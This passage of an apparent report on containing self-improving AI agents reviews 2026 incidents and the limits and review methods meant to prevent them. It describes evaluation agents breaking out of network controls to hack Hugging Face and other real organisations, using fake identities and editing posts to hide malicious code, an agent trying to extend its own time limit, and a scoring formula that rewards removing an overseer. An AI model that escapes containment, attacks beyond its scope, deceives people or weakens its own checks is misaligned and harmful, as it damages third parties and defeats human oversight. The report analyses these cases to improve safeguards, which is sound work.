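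Within about a day, the agents had found other previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them send requests to the internet through it. They also set up a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old notes, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and the model still tended to look for such channels.

The table follows the intrusion from the rebuild to OpenAI's response, using the times in OpenAI's technical report.

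| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt package service goes online | 6 July, 01:16 | – |
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| Agents run code on an outside company's cloud service | 9 July, 08:30 | 32 hours |
| An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face login tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | 25 hours |
| A Hugging Face machine discloses internal secrets | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 hours |
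| An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face machine | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours |
| Agents copy a private 731 MB benchmark file to OpenAI's environment | 12 July, 17:28 | 25 hours |
| Agents copy Hugging Face's source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 7 hours |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert that leads to discovery | 19 July, 12:03 | 6 days, 11 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation | 19 July, 17:37 | 6 hours |

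Modal ran the outside cloud service. One of its customers had left an application open without a password, and the agents used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Modal's own isolation held. The Hugging Face tokens came from a public dataset, where their owners had exposed them by mistake. The agents then uploaded specially made datasets that made Hugging Face's processing machines reveal secrets and later run commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

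Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the daily total peaked at 7,677 on 11 July. That averages more than five actions a minute, too many for a person to examine one by one as they happened.

The two companies' timelines differ by several hours, but this does not change the order of the main stages. According to Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's timeline, the agents first ran a command with full administrator rights on the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code there to 08:30 and the first administrator access to 11:34.

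### What the agents took, and who noticed

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one server. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. Hugging Face's customers were harmed much less. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and datasets.

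The narrow choice of customer data fits both companies' explanation that the agents were looking for answers to their test. The agents gained nothing from this search. Most had already worked out the correct flag from the benchmark's public code. The benchmark's published description also requires agents to use the intended weakness, and agents kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check whether they had used that weakness.

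Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the agents from a combination of those signals. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then used an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers.

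OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, about eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal research network. Between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation, they read 956 stored secrets and took over a research cluster. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies established the connection.

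OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in that reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so this does not show how well the system would detect a different kind of attack.

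Hugging Face's records independently support the central account, but the account of earlier events inside OpenAI relies more on OpenAI's own investigation. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and behaviour without payment from OpenAI, focusing mainly on 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that their investigators had six days on site and that OpenAI excluded the earlier break-outs from their review.

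### What carries over to self-improving systems

The frequency of attacks in July is a poor guide to what a self-improving coding agent would do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with safeguards removed, and they did not rewrite their own scaffolds or weights. A self-improving system such as Hyperagents works on tasks that do not ask for attacks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and control software of a commercial product.

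The weakness in the network design does apply to self-improving systems. Hyperagents also lets its agents install packages from a mirror, and if a mirror with broad internet access had an exploitable flaw, agents could use it to get around the network restrictions, whether or not they modify themselves.

Self-improving systems also have a built-in store that passes discoveries from one run to the next, which OpenAI's agents had to improvise. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier attack. After a similar incident, the operator of a self-improving system would have to clean up its archive and shared notes as well as the damaged servers.

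Difficult tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Self-improving systems may face impossible tasks too. The audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the DGM used, found many tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that cannot pass such a test with a correct solution has more to gain from looking for a way around it.

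OpenAI found training tasks in which a model received a reward after breaking into parts of its environment, and this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Selecting scaffolds by benchmark score might encourage similar probing, but the July incident is only indirect evidence for this because OpenAI's training changed weights rather than a scaffold.

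### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a security testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Nobody noticed until the review, although the earliest incident dated from April.

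In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In each run, it identified the system as real at some point in its reasoning but continued.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In its reasoning, the model had correctly noted that publishing the package would be an attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

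In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from its older models to its newer ones, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish it.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how many of the environments had an open connection and on what the tasks led the models to attack, so it is not a general escape rate.

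OpenAI's agents had also been using ordinary websites to communicate. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI classed one such case as misaligned behaviour rather than a security incident. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) found more than ten other websites the agents had used for unauthorised communication. According to Reuters, none of this amounted to hacking. That makes it harder to catch, because a monitor that looks for break-ins may miss an agent that posts a note on a public page.

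OpenAI's network controls failed again on 20 September, after the company had begun strengthening them. Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent in a training run got past DNS filtering and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Access to a chatbot is particularly useful to a restricted agent because the chatbot can both supply outside information and reason about the task.

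### The UK institute's tests

AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated company networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). Many of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the 19 are not independent cases.

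In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier in place.

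AISI's security team noticed the activity because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

The task instructions were partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within its rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the open internet. But the mistake in the prompt does not explain every case, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

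AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship model, in a full simulation, so no real person or system was at risk. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026. With the cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches people's computers by tampering with software they install.

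OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. The company runs models without the safeguards of its commercial products on difficult or impossible tasks, and measures how often they go beyond the authorised target. It reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement gave these figures but left out independent findings that appear in Astra's system card.

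The two tests may disagree partly because they count different things. To complete a supply-chain attack, a model must both attempt it and have the skill to finish. Astra is more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its success rate on easy real-world hacking challenges was 63%, up from 14% for Sol. Greater skill would raise the completion rate even if Astra attempted no more attacks than its predecessor. Skill cannot fully explain the disagreement, however, because Astra still had to begin each unrequested attack in AISI's simulation. A 0% score on one test of staying within scope is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave in another environment.

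### Configuration errors or growing capability

These incidents may be ordinary configuration errors, which competent operators can find and correct, or models may have become capable enough that ordinary configuration no longer contains them. If the second explanation is right, a set-up that contains a self-improving system today may fail as the system becomes more capable, even if nobody changes the set-up.

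Anthropic's incidents are the clearest case of configuration error. The connection was open, and the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Closing the connection would probably have prevented all three. But the open connection would have mattered much less with a model that could not register an email account, publish a package and use the stolen credentials by itself.

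AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the live-internet incident, having judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It says it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Neither explanation alone fits the incident, because the configuration worked as intended but newer models had made it unsafe.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence for the capability reading. The agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about, which a checklist of known flaws would have missed, and they found new ones after OpenAI blocked an earlier route. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

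But OpenAI had also made ordinary mistakes. Many workloads shared the same login details, and the package service could send requests well beyond the registries it needed. One of the flaws the agents used on 19 July was already public. Staff had seen several warnings in time to act on them, as Axios emphasises in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A separate firewall around the package service could have kept the agents off the open internet even after they exploited an unknown flaw in the service.

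The September DNS case can support either reading. A DNS filter without a firewall behind it would be a configuration weakness, but the failure happened while OpenAI knew of the danger and was working to reduce it. At the least, an operator can know about the problem and still leave a route open.

Most of these failures involved a setting that someone could have corrected, but more capable agents find more such settings and can do more damage with them. They also find new flaws in software that operators have configured sensibly. Operators therefore have to configure permitted services well and also plan for them to fail.

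OpenAI's remedies follow this approach. In the days after the discovery, it removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and moved those workloads into small virtual machines. Its longer-term plan bars high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access, except through a cached service for work that needs it. Two independent layers of network control are meant to keep one failure from opening the whole route. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access and is adding controls that can block an action during an evaluation.

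A self-improving coding system can often run under stricter network limits than a cyber evaluation, because its benchmarks rarely need the live internet. Its operator could fill a package store in advance, disconnect it from outside networks and give each run its own copy, so that one agent's changes would not affect other runs. Agents could then not use the package service to reach the internet or leave messages for each other. However, they could install only the tools the operator had included, which may rule out some useful improvements.

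## What time limits and spending limits bound

Time and spending limits control how long a run can continue and how much memory, storage and money it can use. Their main purpose is to contain faulty programs. They also leave less time for an attack, but this protection is weak. Many of the escape attempts in SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar, so a limit high enough for ordinary work is usually high enough for an escape attempt too.

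### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout (clock time) | A program that never finishes | Heavy use of the machine before time runs out |
| Processor cap | One run slowing down all the others | A run that continues slowly for days |
| Memory cap | A program that grows until the host crashes | Large files on disk |
| Storage cap | Files that fill the disk | A program that calculates endlessly and saves nothing |
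| Process cap | A program that keeps starting copies of itself | A single process that never ends |
| Spending cap on model calls | An endless loop of paid requests to a foundation model | Programs running on the operator's own hardware |

The reliability of a limit depends on what enforces it. If the timer is in code that the agent can edit, the agent can change it. A timer in the surrounding program is safer, as long as that program runs outside the sandbox. If the operating system, container software or hypervisor enforces the limit, the agent can't change it without escaping the sandbox. Spending caps are fairly easy to put out of the agent's reach, because requests to an outside model can pass through a program that the operator controls.

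The timer also has to stop everything the agent started. In Hyperagents, the command tool comes with an instruction to run long commands in the background. The original command then finishes at once, so a timer that covers only that command would not stop the background job. Shutting down the whole container ends the background job, but not a job the agent has started on somebody else's computer.

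Some systems let the agent choose a time limit within a range. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes research agents that run studies with human participants. The coding agent sets its own timeout so that it can allow more time for slow statistical work, but a hard ceiling overrides any setting above it.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

An agent that can edit its own time limit may try to extend it. Sakana AI and researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia built The AI Scientist to automate machine-learning research, from proposing ideas to writing and running experiments and writing a paper about the results. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection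 of surprising AI behaviour, that the system tried to raise the limit from two hours to four.

This is weak evidence that The AI Scientist would break a rule. The limit seems to have been in the experiment script, which the system was supposed to rewrite, and the prompts that Sakana AI released contain no rule against changing it. The case does show that a limit in code the system can edit is only a default setting. The AI Scientist was editing an experiment, not its own scaffold. The same design mistake could be more serious in a self-improving system because its descendants would inherit the longer limit.

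Other runs failed in ways that a timeout handles badly. In one, the system wrote a script that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of the model it was training at every update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. A disk can fill up well within two hours, but caps on processes and storage would have caught both problems early.

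Accounts of the containment differ. The 2024 paper says the system had minimal direct sandboxing, and a later paper on the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), repeats this. The developers describe a controlled sandbox in the account that Dharna and colleagues collected. The developers also say such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current levels of capability, but they worry about what a more devious agent might try.

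A simple repair is to move the timer outside the code that the agent can edit. In *CodeScientist* (2025), which describes a similar research system, the container ends each debugging attempt after two hours and keeps whatever files the experiment has saved. The agent would not gain time by rewriting the experiment. Hyperagents likewise keeps its timeout for each iteration outside the code that the system may edit.

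### Why a limit on each run does not bound a lineage

A per-run time limit applies to each run separately, so an experiment with $n$ runs of up to $L$ hours each can use up to $nL$ hours in total. With a one-hour limit, the 4,800 runs of an 80-iteration experiment could use 4,800 hours of running time, or 200 days. Many of those runs can happen in parallel, so the experiment might still finish in a couple of weeks.

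An operator can also fix the number of iterations, as Hyperagents does, but a later experiment can continue from the agents an earlier one produced. Zhang and colleagues took agents from experiments of 100 iterations, transferred them to mathematics grading, and ran another 200 iterations. Each experiment stayed within its limit, but the later versions built on work from both.

Inherited work also increases what a single run can achieve. The useful work available by the end of run $n$ is roughly

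$$W_n = w_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} k_i$$

where $w_n$ is the work the run does itself and $k_i$ is the work that run $i$ saved in a form that run $n$ can use. A timeout limits $w_n$. The sum can keep growing.

The persistent memory where the Hyperagents meta agents stored their notes increased this sum. In a note from 7 January 2026, a meta agent recorded that version 66 was accepting 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, and attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous change. Less than three minutes later, another note described a correction that listed explicit grounds for rejecting a paper and made rejection the default in borderline cases. A full evaluation of 100 papers uses about half a million tokens, but a later version could learn the result and a proposed explanation by reading a few lines.

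The meta agents' score tracker compares the average of the five latest scores with the average of the five before them, so a later version doesn't have to repeat the tests to check whether recent changes are helping. Nobody had asked for either tool, and there is no sign that the system built them to evade a time limit. They improved its results and made the limit on each run less restrictive.

Deleting the notes after each iteration would only partly restore the limit, because the code also stores earlier work. In the robotics experiment, version 8 added a description of the simulator's valid variables to the agent's instructions. This ended the failures caused by invented variables, and versions 12 and 13 refined the description. Every descendant that kept the description started with that information.

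One meta agent wrote itself a schedule based on the number of iterations left. It planned fundamental changes while more than five remained, refinements after that, and only cautious fixes in the last two. The schedule was sensible, but a limit can therefore affect what kind of changes a system makes as well as how many. A reviewer who checked only the final iterations would miss the most ambitious edits.

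### A fixed hour allows more work as agents improve

An agent with a 60-minute limit may finish tasks that would take a person much longer, because it may work much faster than a person. A newer model may get more done in the same hour.

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later measurements gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the Opus 4.6 figure is the latest of these that the tasks can measure properly.

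METR's January data showed the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave an estimate of roughly four months.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the work an agent does per hour also doubled every four months. To hold the work per run constant, an operator would have to shorten the limit to

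$$L(t) = L_0 \cdot 2^{-t/4}$$

where $L_0$ is the original limit and $t$ is the time in months. A 60-minute limit would fall to 30 minutes after four months, 15 after eight and 7.5 after a year. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With 89 days the limit after a year would be about 3.5 minutes, and with 196 days about 16.5.

METR's data do not establish the assumption behind this calculation. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long they take the agent. If a new model can complete tasks twice as long but takes twice as long on them, its work per hour has not changed. A model could also reach a longer horizon by making fewer mistakes at the same speed. An operator who wanted to set limits this way would have to measure how quickly the system works on its own tasks.

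Even if the assumption held, shortening the timeout might not be practical. A better model does not make a software package install faster or a simulated robot train in less time. In a chip-design task that Ganesan gave to the Infinity Machine, one full evaluation took about 10 to 12 minutes on eight processor cores. A 7.5-minute limit would have stopped it before it produced a score. With separate limits on model use and machine time, the operator can tighten the limit on model use without cutting off slow tests.

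### Spending caps and total budgets

In The Infinity Machine, each agent run can last up to about an hour and, by default, spend up to $4 on model calls. A program outside the agent's control checks spending against the cap before every call. Because a run can end at any point, agents must keep their latest solution saved. The system also rejects a change to its own scaffold if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much as the current one. This check stopped it from adopting its own playbook.

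The two caps work better together than alone. A relative cap allows costs to compound. If every accepted change used the full allowance, costs would be 7.6 times as high after five changes and almost 58 times as high after ten. The cap on each run stops this growth. A run that started at 60 cents would reach the $4 cap by the fifth such change.

Neither cap fixes the total cost of a research problem. A problem typically receives up to about fifteen runs, which could cost $60 at the default cap. The most expensive problem, a search for planets in telescope data, used about $58 of model calls across all its sessions. Model spending also excludes other computing costs. A language-model training task cost $9.47 in model calls, plus at least about $25 for the graphics processor that did the training.

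The alternative is a total budget, with one account for a whole lineage. Every run draws on the account, whether it modifies the system or scores it, and the remaining balance follows a version that someone copies into a new experiment. If run $i$ costs $c_i$ and the budget is $B$, the rule is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \le B$$

A spending limit should cover machine time as well as model calls. Once the money is spent, the system can't make further changes until a person adds more.

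Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations on paper review and robotics use 83.6 million tokens, with 33 million for self-modification and the rest for scoring. If the evolved agents used twice the estimated number of tokens in every iteration, a limit of 100 iterations would allow about 167 million tokens, while a budget of 83.6 million tokens would end the experiment after about 50 iterations.

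A total budget becomes less restrictive over time too. Model prices can fall, and a more capable model can do more with the same number of tokens, so an operator who replaces the foundation model would need to set a new budget. A budget can stop a long, expensive search for a weakness, but not a damaging action that takes one inexpensive command, because it limits spending regardless of whether the work is harmful.

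Tight limits can also stop a system before it makes useful improvements. In one of the mathematics-grading experiments, Hyperagents introduced its checklists and decision tree only in version 168. These made its grading much more consistent, and a limit of 100 iterations would have prevented them. The Infinity Machine's successful runs usually cost between $0.60 and $4, so a $1 cap would probably have cut some of them off before they found anything.

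Limits can also weaken results without stopping the work. Under CodeScientist's instructions, an agent that keeps running out of time should use less data, perhaps half, and record that it did so. The experiment then finishes, but with less evidence behind its conclusion. This is still better than leaving the agent to find its own solution, which in the AI Scientist's case was to try to double its time limit.

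Operators can reduce the drawbacks of a low total budget by pausing the experiment when the budget runs out instead of ending it. The archive keeps every version, so the system can continue from the same point if the people who examine the changes decide to fund more.

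## How much self-modification people and automated reviewers can check

Pausing a self-improving system for review helps only if people can get through the changes it has already made. Suppose that the system produces modifications at rate $a$ and people review them at a lower rate $r$. After time $t$ the backlog of unreviewed modifications is

$$B(t) = (a-r)\,t$$

The DGM produced about six new agents a day, so a reviewer who could read eight a day would have kept up. At 60 a day, the same reviewer would have had 728 unread agents after two weeks and needed another 91 days to read them. If one of those agents turned out to be bad, the reviewer would also have had to deal with every agent descended from it.

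The number of versions is a poor measure of how much reviewers have to read. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 source lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. At an assumed review rate of 400 lines an hour, keeping up would take about 122 reviewer-hours a day, or full-time work for 15 people. Ten people each reading for six hours a day would have about 271,000 lines left when the port was finished. At 200 lines an hour, the reviewer-hours needed each day would double.

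The port was in one respect easier to check than a self-modification. A port is supposed to preserve what a program does, so reviewers can compare the new version with the old one. With a self-modification, somebody has to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable, because the system is supposed to behave differently afterwards.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Organisations can keep unread changes from piling up by approving them with less scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the shared code. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

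| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

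Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Based on the combined figures in the table, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, and the number without one by a factor of about four. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check agents' work in time.

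Overall waiting times fell in 2026 because more changes bypassed review with written human comments, not because the company got faster at careful review. Among pull requests that received such a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first commit to completion at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

Standard measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository, but new features increased by almost as much.

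He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that lighter review works as well. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when approval has become easier. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, and people were examining less of the code. The measures also miss code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. In a self-improving system, they would miss objective hacking too, because a change that games the evaluator raises the score and gives nobody an obvious reason to undo it.

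### The volume inside AI companies

Companies that build AI models report a larger increase in output than He and colleagues found at a company that sells customer-support software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But more code still takes longer to review. If a colleague once needed an hour to review an engineer's daily output, reading eight times as much with the same care would take a full working day.

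Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, as of August 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The definition does not require that person to understand the result.

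These are Anthropic's own figures, and they do not measure how carefully its staff review the code. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. This differs from the DGM's loop because people at Anthropic choose the goals and approve the work, but it is a much larger case of AI systems helping to build their successors.

Public code repositories provide some evidence about reviewers' attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. In changes without detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level, and to 36% of that level for changes with detectable AI use. Accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, probably with automation, received the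 least attention. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about half.

Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line without being careless, because a change that is twice as long may not need twice as many comments, and a developer may have questioned the agent before submitting its code. But the steady 80% review rate shows that counting reviewed changes can hide a large drop in written feedback. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

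### What a sample can catch

When people can't read every modification, they can read a sample. Suppose they choose a random fraction $s$ of modifications and recognise a share $d$ of the bad ones they read. The chance that $k$ independent bad changes all escape is

$$(1-sd)^k$$

The table assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad changes they read.

| Share reviewed | One bad change escapes | Ten bad changes all escape | Average number of the ten that escape |
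|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 43% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 100% | 20% | about 1 in 10 million | 2 |

If ten changes are bad, reviewing a random tenth of all changes gives a better-than-even chance of finding at least one of them, but about nine still get through. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting a widespread problem, provided that reviewers then search for the other cases, but it will probably miss a single dangerous change.

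Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which rely on random sampling. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause releases that depend on that work until someone fixed the gap. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance would take 90 audits at a failure rate of 5% and, by the same calculation, 459 at a rate of 1%.

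These numbers assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only 80%, 21 audits would be needed instead of 17. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI company, so its real detection rate is unknown. But unlike a count of approvals, the scheme tests whether the people who approved a change understood it.

Reviewers may recognise a smaller share of bad changes as AI-written code starts to look better. Software practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) report that clean, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less alert to subtle bugs. They also say code is harder to check when no human author can explain the reasons behind it. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a self-improving system could cause both problems, since its reviewers may have only the meta agent's explanation for a change.

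Self-modifications are also unlikely to be independent of one another. One misunderstanding in a meta agent's instructions can produce the same fault many times, and a reviewer who misses it once may miss it every time. A bad change passes to later versions built on it, so reading a complete later version gives a reviewer another chance to notice a fault that would appear only once in a review of changed lines.

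Operators are more likely to catch problems if they choose which changes to read than if they only sample at random. A change to the code that starts programs or contacts the network deserves more attention than a change to how files are displayed. Bodkin and colleagues recommend also reviewing some changes at random, so that auditors can track the failure rate over time.

### An overseer inside a self-improving agent

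Automated reviewers can check far more than people can, and some review a change while the agent is still making it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes one such reviewer in a system called SICA. Like the DGM, SICA edits its own scaffold and keeps an archive of scored versions. The best version so far writes the next one. In a run of 15 iterations, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

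SICA's overseer is a language model that runs alongside the working agents. By default, the system calls it every 30 seconds and after important events. It receives a record of the agents' calls to one another, their messages and their tool use, and it checks for loops, repeated work and departures from the task. It can send a working agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel it. A single self-modification can take around an hour, enough time for about 120 checks. A person could hardly check one run that often, let alone many at once.

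The overseer was designed to keep agents on task, so it may miss a harmful modification if the agent works on it steadily, without seeming stuck or distracted. The record it reads also leaves out parts of long messages and files, so it may not see the harmful lines.

The agent can also modify the overseer, because Robeyns and colleagues opened its tools, sub-agents and oversight mechanisms to self-improvement. They choose the best version by a formula that gives half the weight to benchmark results, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed. The cost penalty rises in proportion to spending, up to a maximum at $10 per problem. If the overseer cost 40 cents per problem, a version that removed it without affecting benchmark results would gain 0.01, the same as for solving two more tasks in every hundred. Any time saved would also count in its favour. The formula therefore favours cheaper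 oversight unless the overseer improves results enough to offset the cost and time it adds.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

More recent AI reviewers examine a finished change before it takes effect, and they have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed in real software. They gave an AI reviewer the pull request that introduced each bug, without saying that it contained a bug, and checked whether the reviewer's five most important comments identified it.

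On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best automated reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. The best reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged. Many of these had already got past human review, which is a strong argument for using automated reviewers.

AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on code from private industrial projects, which contained more bugs that a reviewer could confirm only with knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large or varied changes and on faults that depended on distant parts of the code. A self-improving scaffold is likely to produce such faults, because a small edit to a prompt or shared tool can affect everything the agent does.

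Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers spent most of their time reading and rarely ran the code. The best reviewer ran code in 9.7% of its turns. Misleading comments in the code or misleading descriptions of the change fooled some reviewers. A meta agent may write both for its own modifications, so it would be safer for the reviewer to work out what a change does before reading the explanation.

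The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how often AI reviewers catch faults that people never notice. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer that identified a bug in one of its five comments would have rejected the change.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested that decision. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites, at three levels of effort. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but they could not see the benchmark's tests or the official fix.

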